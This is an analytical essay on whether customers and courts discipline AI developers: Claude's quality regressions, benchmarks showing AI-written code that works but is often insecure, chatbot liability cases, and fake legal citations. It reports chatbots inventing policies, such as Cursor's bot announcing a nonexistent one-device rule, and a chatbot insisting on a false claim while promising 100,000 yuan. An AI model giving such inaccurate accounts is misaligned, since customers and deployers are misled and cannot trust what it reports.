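Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in Claude's answers, which users had been reporting, to three faults in the systems that run its models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, this rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another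 fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records fixes for every fault by 12 September and the full explanation on 17 September. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit".

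Users complained again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change in 2026 | Introduced | Undone or fixed | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
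| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find and fix the problems because users sent in reports or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files that was attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She concluded that Claude had switched from reading the relevant files first to editing first, and that nobody could trust it with complex engineering. Several other users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

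This is close to what the theory of market discipline describes. Expert customers who used the product constantly noticed a fault, blamed the right company, complained in public and in some cases left. Anthropic then fixed the fault, reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised to test future changes more broadly. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems".

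Users' complaints did not bring a quick fix, however. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. That made the cause hard to find, and some users assumed the fault was their own. The first change stayed in place for 34 days, even though users began to object soon after it was made.

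Anthropic made the first change, reducing the default amount of reasoning, because other users had complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Its tests suggested that the change would make Claude slightly less intelligent on most tasks. Complaints about speed therefore helped cause the loss of quality that customers later complained about. Most users kept the lower setting, even after Anthropic added notices telling them that they could change it.

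Users noticed the difference, and their complaints got the change reversed. If less reasoning had instead meant a few more security holes in code that otherwise worked, they would have enjoyed the faster answers without noticing a problem to report.

### Code that works but is not secure

Security holes are often latent defects, which pass the checks made at delivery and come to light later or never. Veracode, which sells tools for finding such holes, has tested code written by AI models for them since 2025. It gives each model 80 short programming tasks that can be completed safely or unsafely, and the instructions do not mention security. The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. Veracode's own scanning software then checks the code for the relevant flaw.

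The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports that the average security pass rate in Veracode's July 2026 report was 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. Nearly all the code compiled. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into a web page that other people open. The best model in the latest round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68%, compared with 72% for the previous year's best.

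Veracode puts some of the blame on the market. It argues that companies compete on "time to working code" and that secure and insecure code usually produce the same output on typical inputs. Veracode benefits from alarm about insecure code, and its figures do not measure how many flaws reach customers, because it tested the models without agents, safeguards or human review. I put more weight on the lack of change between the two years than on the 56% itself, because a scanner that was too strict would lower the score in both years. A different mix of models could still affect the comparison.

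A second industry-funded study had similar results. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four models on 200 tasks. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. In several cases a model's planning notes included the right defence but its code did not.

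Academic researchers have found the same gap. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, one of the two benchmarks Kabanov used. The researchers searched open-source projects for security holes that programmers had fixed. For each one, they took the code from before the fix, removed the affected feature and asked an AI agent to write it again. One set of tests checked whether the new feature worked, and another checked whether it had the same security hole.

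The agent that produced the most working features, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, got 57% of the 186 tasks working and 11.8% both working and secure. A programmer who tested only whether features worked would reject about 43 of every 100 and accept 57, but about 45 of those 57, nearly four in five, would be vulnerable.

One of the security holes was in a password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent's code ran faster in some cases than in others. People logging in wouldn't notice the difference, but an attacker could use it to work out which usernames exist.

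Wu and colleagues tested six newer agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and checked security by attacking the finished program. In one attempt, the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports and exports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The service passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because instructions hidden in uploaded files could control what kinds of object it created. Two other models used a safe way of reading the files and passed all the tests.

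| Study | Models tested | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 models | 13–57% | 4–13% |
| Kabanov, reported by Lagonsin | 2026 models | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2026 models | 74–91% | 16–25% |

Wu and colleagues include Alibaba employees, and Alibaba's Qwen was one of the six models tested. Qwen was also used to help write the tests and task descriptions. It ranked in the middle, which is weak evidence that these ties did not bias the results in its favor.

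These percentages don't apply to ordinary code, because the researchers chose tasks where security was easy to get wrong. They also don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. SusVibes includes only features that a human programmer originally got wrong. The studies do show that a customer who knows that code works still knows little about whether it is secure.

Asking a model for secure code can help a good deal. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task requesting code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by about 16 points, and a fourth by only 1. The share of working code barely changed. Some models can therefore write secure code more often than they do by default, and a developer could fix part of the problem without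 waiting for a better model.

Kabanov found that a similar prompt added only 1 to 8 points on SusVibes tasks. He got better results when he had the models list possible threats before writing the code and review it afterwards. With these steps, 47% to 56% of the answers were secure and working, but the extra checks used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In terms of the reputation formula, a company that skips such checks saves a significant amount of money and runs little risk that a customer will notice.

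### Do programmers know how well the tools work?

Even experienced programmers can misjudge whether AI speeds up their work. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

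The trial was small, and the tools are now old. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, says METR warned that the new participants in its February 2026 follow-up may not have been typical, and called its result for them "very weak evidence". Neither study settles whether today's assistants save time. The participants' mistake about their own speed is more relevant to market discipline, because customers who think a tool saves them time will keep paying for it even if it doesn't.

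He and colleagues have much more data, but only from one company. They followed 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Only part of the rise was due to AI. Their main estimate, which compares programmers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

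Quality did not clearly decline. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, but reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

A flat revert rate is good evidence that the new code did not cause many obvious failures, because programmers would have removed code that crashed on release. It is weaker evidence about small bugs, which programmers often fix without reverting the whole change. He and his colleagues also looked for such fixes and found no sign of an unusual number in the two weeks after an AI-written change, though they call that check only suggestive. Because the revert rate is a share and the company's total volume grew 3.1 times, a constant rate would still mean about three times as many reverts.

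Most importantly, programmers can't revert a fault until someone notices it. The 45 vulnerable features in the SusVibes example would not affect the revert rate until someone discovered the vulnerabilities. According to He and colleagues, their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

People at the company also reviewed code less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one colleague fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company still had competent evaluators, but each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

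Evidence is mixed on whether code written with AI gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For those that did, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after accounting for who submitted them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Outsiders' AI-assisted work got less scrutiny than that of a project's core members, although outsiders' work got more scrutiny when no AI was involved. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it covers drew more comments on average than those from people.

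*Vibe Coding* also cites less comforting data on what happens after release, covering 22,000 programmers and drawn from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams' records. By May 2026, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. These figures don't show that AI caused the bugs, but incidents are closer than reverts to what a software company's customers experience.

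### People who cannot read the code

Many people now make software without being programmers. Vibe coding, a term coined by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving the code to the AI. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs large EU computer systems for borders and justice, warns that software made this way is likely to have errors and potentially severe security gaps unless someone reviews it rigorously.

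A vibe coder can still discipline the seller over visible failures. Someone who asks for a booking page can try to make a booking and switch sellers if it doesn't work. But she can't review the code as a professional might have, so the page's security is a credence good for her. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which about 75% of respondents were vibe coding and 90% of those were satisfied, and another in which programmers with less than a year's experience were much more likely to be optimistic about vibe coding. Their satisfaction is evidence to a developer that the software works in the ways they can see.

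The harm may also fall on somebody else. If the booking page leaks its customers' addresses, the customers are unlikely to know that an AI wrote it, let alone which one. Its owner may not know which AI wrote it either if she used a website builder that runs on another company's model.

Professional teams can make up for some of this with security scanners, specialist reviewers or a second model. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of their six agents produced secure, working code on 44% of the tasks, while the best single agent did so on 25%, so a second model might well catch holes that the first one left. A vibe coder could use the same tools or ask for secure code, but she would have to know that she needed to. The company selling her the coding tool could run the checks by default, but it would have to absorb the extra computing cost or charge more than a rival whose tool produced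 apps that looked just as good to her.

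## Who pays when a support chatbot is wrong?

A traveller who gets a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot can complain to the airline or fly with a competitor, but only the airline, as the deployer, can put pressure on the model's developer. The developer may never hear about the error, because the traveller may not report it or the airline may not pass the report on. If customers reported one error in five and deployers passed on one report in five, developers would hear about only 4% of errors. Deployers often don't need to pass a report on, because they can correct the help page the chatbot draws on, tighten its instructions or send certain questions to staff. These fixes help the airline's own customers but not those of other companies using the same model.

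A support chatbot's mistakes are easier to recognise than those AI makes in many other uses, because the company knows its own refund policy and can spot a wrong answer once somebody shows it the conversation.

### An airline's refund advice

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a refund the day before flying home.

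In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The complaint had reached the deployer, which apparently meant to fix the fault but still refused to pay Moffatt.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had carelessly given a customer inaccurate information, and the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline had not explained why customers should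 have to check one part of its website against another.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damages | C$650.88 |
| Interest before judgment | C$36.14 |
| Tribunal fees | C$125.00 |
| Total | C$812.02 |

On the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been C$20 higher, because two slips in its arithmetic each saved Air Canada C$10.

The ruling came 15 months after the conversation. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued a claim worth less than C$900, when many customers would have given up. The award was too small to matter to an airline, although the publicity may have cost it more. It is also unclear whether any AI developer felt pressure. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

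### A promise the developer did not have to keep

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a claim against a developer. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot described a campus that did not exist, repeated the claim when Liang objected, and said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

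The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and the case became widely known in January. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains the reasoning. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise, and that the developer had not used this one to offer compensation. Liang could not reasonably rely on such a promise from a system whose answers are partly random. The court also classed the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault. The developer had displayed prominent warnings and used the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, and Liang had not shown that he lost anything.

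Air Canada was in a different position from the developer of a general assistant because it sets its own refund policy and chose to tell customers about it through a chatbot. It could have tested the chatbot on common fare questions before putting it on the website. The developer of a general assistant cannot check most answers in advance because users ask about every subject.

The two decisions also differ on how much users should check. Rivers saw no reason for customers to double-check an airline's account of its own fares. In a Chinese newspaper report on the Hangzhou case, Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a senior judge of the court says that people should treat AI as an aid to looking things up and verify its answers in several places. Both views are sensible for the products concerned, because a university applicant can check an answer with the university, while an airline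 customer who asks the airline has already gone to the right source.

The distinction is less clear for the promise of 100,000 yuan, which concerned the developer's own money. If Liang had asked the developer's support chatbot about a refund on his subscription, he could have argued more strongly that it spoke for the company. The two cases don't establish that deployers always pay and developers never do, since they also come from different legal systems, and Moffatt had spent money while Liang had no proven loss.

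A later German case supports holding deployers responsible. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot falsely claimed that its two managing directors held specialist medical titles. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). The judgment was not yet final in June, and an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was allowed (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). Because a consumer association brought the case, no patient had to sue or prove a loss.

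Elsewhere the law is less settled. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported South African case on a company's chatbot. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects English courts to reason much as Rivers did, but says it is still uncertain who is responsible when another company supplies the AI. This matters for market discipline because a developer has a direct reason to reduce errors if the deployer can recover its losses from it. If the deployer can't, it must rely on its power to renegotiate or leave.

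### Companies that changed course

In April 2025, Sam, the support chatbot of the coding-tool company Cursor, told a programmer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that no such policy existed, but that word of it had spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Cursor's correction reached users. Some users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, replied on Reddit that customers could use several machines and blamed "a front-line AI support bot." Cursor then began labelling AI replies in its email support.

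The market quickly disciplined Cursor, the deployer. The supposed rule affected every subscriber who used two computers, and they could discuss it in public. But Truell mentioned only Cursor's own bot in his reply, so customers had no particular reason to think worse of whichever company had trained the model.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and would add an estimated $40 million to its profit that year. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting human agents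 again so that customers could always speak to a person.

Klarna kept the assistant. By November 2025, the company said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna had added people for cases where customers wanted them and continued to automate the rest. Its early satisfaction figures either did not reflect the loss of quality or predated it.

At Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, the pressure came mainly from staff. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying it had not adequately considered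 all the relevant business factors.

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both found that automation could save less, or reduce quality more, than they had expected. Neither published how often its bot gave customers wrong answers. Klarna responded by hiring people and Commonwealth Bank by keeping its staff, and neither publicly demanded a better model from a developer.

### Errors that save the company money

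A chatbot that promises too much soon costs its company money. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too good. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites an unverified Reddit post about a chatbot that offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. A company learns of such an offer as soon as the customer tries to use it, whether or not the company has to honour it.

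A chatbot that refuses a valid claim may save the company money. Suppose it promises $100 refunds to 1,000 customers who aren't entitled to them and refuses $100 refunds to 1,000 who are. If 80% of the customers wrongly promised refunds collect them, the company loses $80,000 and has good reason to investigate. If 10% of those with a valid claim object and win, the company pays $10,000 and keeps $90,000 that it owes.

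Some of the other 900 customers may leave. But if each one's future business is worth $90, losing them all would cost the company $81,000, and it would still come out ahead. With $20 refunds, it would keep only $18,000 and would lose money overall if more than 22% of the 900 left. Leaving therefore punishes a company much more effectively for wrongly refusing small refunds than large ones, provided the customers would otherwise have used it for years.

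A company can miss chatbot errors that harm customers, without meaning to cheat anyone, if it looks harder at errors that appear in its accounts as losses than at errors that don't. Its measures of success may add to the problem. If it counts every conversation that ends without reaching a member of staff as resolved, a customer who gives up "looks like a win", as the consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*.

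A chatbot can harm a customer without saying anything false. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" and receives an accurate reply, but the message never reaches the staff who handle disputes. The customer may think the dispute is under way and discover the mistake only after a deadline has passed. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed failure to recognise disputes among the recurring risks of banks' chatbots, along with wrong answers and poor access to staff.

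There is little direct evidence for this asymmetry. A low number of complaints about wrongful refusals would not disprove it, because complaints would be rare if the asymmetry were real. A proper test would compare a sample of chatbot refusals and promises with what each customer was owed. No company seems to have published one, but a consumer group could run a similar test by posing as customers with known entitlements.

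American health insurance provides indirect evidence of how often people challenge a refusal. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers on the federal marketplace denied in 2023. The insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so insurers would probably have reversed a smaller share of the other denials. Still, the figures suggest that many people accept a refusal they could have overturned, even when the sum is large. It is not known whether they would accept a chatbot's refusal as readily.

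Cursor's invented policy is a partial counterexample, since it denied customers something they had paid for and still caused an immediate outcry. But it was a general rule, so when one user posted about it, thousands of others could see that it affected them too. Other customers would recognise little of their own situation in a refusal based on the details of one person's claim.

Some governments have focused on customers who cannot get past the chatbot. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January businesses in the state must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. New York City has also proposed customer-service rules. Access to a person makes it easier to challenge a refusal, but only for customers who suspect the refusal was wrong.

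### Who pays for a safer model

Deployers that lose money when a chatbot makes errors can reduce those errors by training the model further on their own data or by paying the developer to do it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this choice for one developer and several competing deployers. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings and so damage the agencies' reputations.

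The developer first decides how much safety data to collect and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers decide how much data to add, and finally compete for customers. A deployer's cost per unit of sales is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here, a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model, and b measures the avoidable cost of errors. The deployer collects k pieces of safety data and the developer contributes n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, accounts for the developer's general data being less useful for a particular deployer's task, and β measures how quickly more data reduces errors.

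Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. This gain encourages the agency to invest, but its rivals' losses partly offset the gain for the industry as a whole. With five deployers selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas give about 53% more effective safety data than would maximise combined profit. That is still about 3% less than would be best if customers' gains from the market were also counted. More competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits that pay for the data.

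The developer may invest too little in preventing errors. Tsoy assumes that errors don't directly harm the developer's reputation, so it benefits from preventing them only by charging higher fees. One improvement to the model helps every deployer, but the developer has to share the gain with each of them. If ρ is 0.5, the deployers are also investing, and the developer charges by subscription and gets half the gain, it collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise combined profit. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid it to invest more, but each negotiates separately.

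This shortfall doesn't make chatbots less safe as long as deployers add enough data of their own to make up for it. But the industry wastes money, because each deployer pays separately for work that the developer could have done once. Safety suffers when deployers stop adding data and rely on a developer that does too little.

Tsoy also considers who should be liable. Moving part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer doesn't change how much anyone invests, because the developer recovers the cost through its fees. Adding new liability increases investment if more training can prevent most of the errors. Otherwise, it may mainly reduce profits, leaving less reason to invest.

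The model covers lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer with more data, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real deployers, and its main welfare measure leaves out the direct harm that errors do to customers.

It also assumes that errors cost the deployer money. b is clearly positive for a chatbot that gives away refunds, but it may be zero or even negative for one that wrongly refuses claims nobody contests. In that case, neither the deployer nor the developer has a financial reason to prevent the error.

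## Why are fake legal citations caught when other bad legal advice is not?

In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other side's filings. By contrast, a company may never discover that its chatbot wrongly refused a refund, because most customers don't argue.

Lawyers in many countries support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Anyone with access to a legal database can use a citation to check quickly, and without legal judgement, whether the decision exists. The opposing lawyer has a motive to check, because clients pay lawyers to find weaknesses in the other side's case. If the decision doesn't exist, the judge can punish whoever cited it. Few of an AI model's other mistakes are as likely to be caught.

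### From one brief to 2,000 decisions

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and supplied copies that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

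Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first loaded its full text and added links to the cases it cited. Both removed the text within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and both now put a warning on decisions that discuss fake citations.

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material generated by AI, usually fake citations. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not established. Many entries record only a warning. His list tripled in less than ten months.

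| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Late April 2026 | 1,340 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 29 May 2026 | 1,502 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, took the October figure from Charlotin's site, and the rest are Charlotin's own running totals.

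Charlotin added decisions at a steady pace through 2026, about five a day both from late December to late May and from then until October. About 90% of the first 712 decisions dated from 2025, or fewer than two a day for that year. The pace of additions is only a rough guide to how often courts were finding fakes, because some additions were older decisions that Charlotin learned of late.

The increase since 2025 could have several causes, including wider use of AI for legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If three times as many filings used AI and the share of them containing a fake citation fell by half, the number of filings with fake citations would still rise by 50%.

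Detection has probably improved too. Judges now know what to look for, readers send cases to Charlotin, and companies sell software that checks citations. Charlotin developed one of these checkers, so he benefits from attention to the problem, but anyone can look up the decisions he lists.

Even so, the list must leave out many fakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fakes go unnoticed, that courts don't mention every fake they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. According to the UNC Law Library, Charlotin's list included about 720 entries from U.S. federal courts and 340 from state courts in early June 2026, although the vast majority of cases are filed in state courts.

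The totals therefore can't show whether AI models make up cases more or less often than they used to. Researchers could find out by taking a random sample of filings each year and checking every citation.

If the optimistic argument is right, developers will fix a fault this embarrassing. Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025. He thought the technology would soon improve so much that fake citations would stop being a significant problem. By October 2026 his list had 100 entries, some only suspected or disputed (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His prediction failed, but the models may still have improved, since far more people were using them and that could explain the rise in cases.

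### Errors an opponent would rather not mention

A fake case is the easiest legal error to catch. The table below, which extends one by Hicks, lists errors roughly from easiest to hardest to catch. Hicks works for Free Law Project, which builds free tools for checking citations.

| Error | Who can catch it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Anyone who looks up the citation |
| A false quotation from a real case | Anyone who searches the text of the decision |
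| A real case that a later court overturned | A reader with a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did |
| A real case that does not support the point | Someone who reads the decision carefully |
| A weak argument or needless concession | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |
| Bad advice that nobody files | Often no one |

Courts mostly record errors from the top of this table. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough counts from Charlotin's database when it held about 1,800 decisions, some of which involved several kinds of error. About 1,500 involved made-up cases, 750 involved misdescriptions of real ones, and 500 involved false quotations. Only 30 or so involved outdated law. A court has to read the cited decision to discover a misdescription, so AI models may well misdescribe real cases more often than they make cases up, despite these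 counts.

Opponents are also selective about what they check. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which an American appeals court decided in March 2026, a lawyer cited two cases that did not exist, and the government's lawyers missed them. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) says the fake cases supported a legal standard that neither side disputed. Exposing them would not have changed the argument, which may be why nobody checked them. The lawyer denied using AI and said the citations came from another brief, so fake citations can also spread by copying.

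Opponents check citations more carefully when more is at stake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy court for fake and misquoted citations that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found. Courts sometimes make the offender pay for this checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

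An opposing lawyer has no reason to point out an error that helps her own client. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, recently tested briefs written by AI models. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The judge might notice such a mistake, but in an adversarial system judges mostly decide between the arguments in front of them. The client loses most but is usually the least able to recognise the mistake. Courts are therefore much better at catching overstated claims than unnecessary concessions or missing arguments.

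### The user takes the blame

Courts punish the person who files a fake citation, and that person is the AI company's customer. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its claims are supported. A lawyer can't escape that duty by blaming the software.

In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a California case in May 2025, a lawyer had used Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis. When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer pointed out that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free legal citations." The court imposed a fine anyway and referred the lawyer to the bar, according to Charlotin's entry.

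Penalties vary widely. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill analysed the 587 American entries that involved lawyers. In 158 of them, the court ordered a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Charlotin lists a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. Several courts said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had owned up promptly.

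This gives lawyers a strong reason to check what an AI model writes, but knowing the law does not guarantee that they will. In November 2026 a Delaware judge fined a senior lawyer $2,500 for a brief full of quotations invented by AI. Goble notes in *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output, and the judge said the firm "did the right thing."

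Most of the people courts catch are not lawyers. In Vaquill's count, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 39%. Lee provisionally classifies 64% of his UK entries as involving self-represented people and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Neither count shows which group makes mistakes at a higher rate, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

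Lawyers are better placed than people representing themselves to put pressure on a seller. They appear in court repeatedly, can lose their licences, and may renew a research subscription every year. Someone fighting an eviction may go to court once in her life, and she also uses her chatbot for other things, such as planning meals, so she is unlikely to cancel it over a fake citation. Judges are also often gentler with people without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state courts were not imposing big fines on them.

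Lawyers with the least help get caught most often. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025. Of the 129 law practices and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, which probably explains much of this, but they are also less likely to have a colleague free to check a brief.

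Other buyers must learn which product failed before its developer loses business, and they can seldom learn this from court records. Of Vaquill's 587 lawyer entries, 117 (20%) named a tool. Charlotin had listed the tool as "Implied" in 321 of the others and "Unidentified" in 145. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn found a tool named in 34 of 114 cases (30%). Charlotin named a tool in only two of the 50 newest entries in late April 2026, which included self-represented people.

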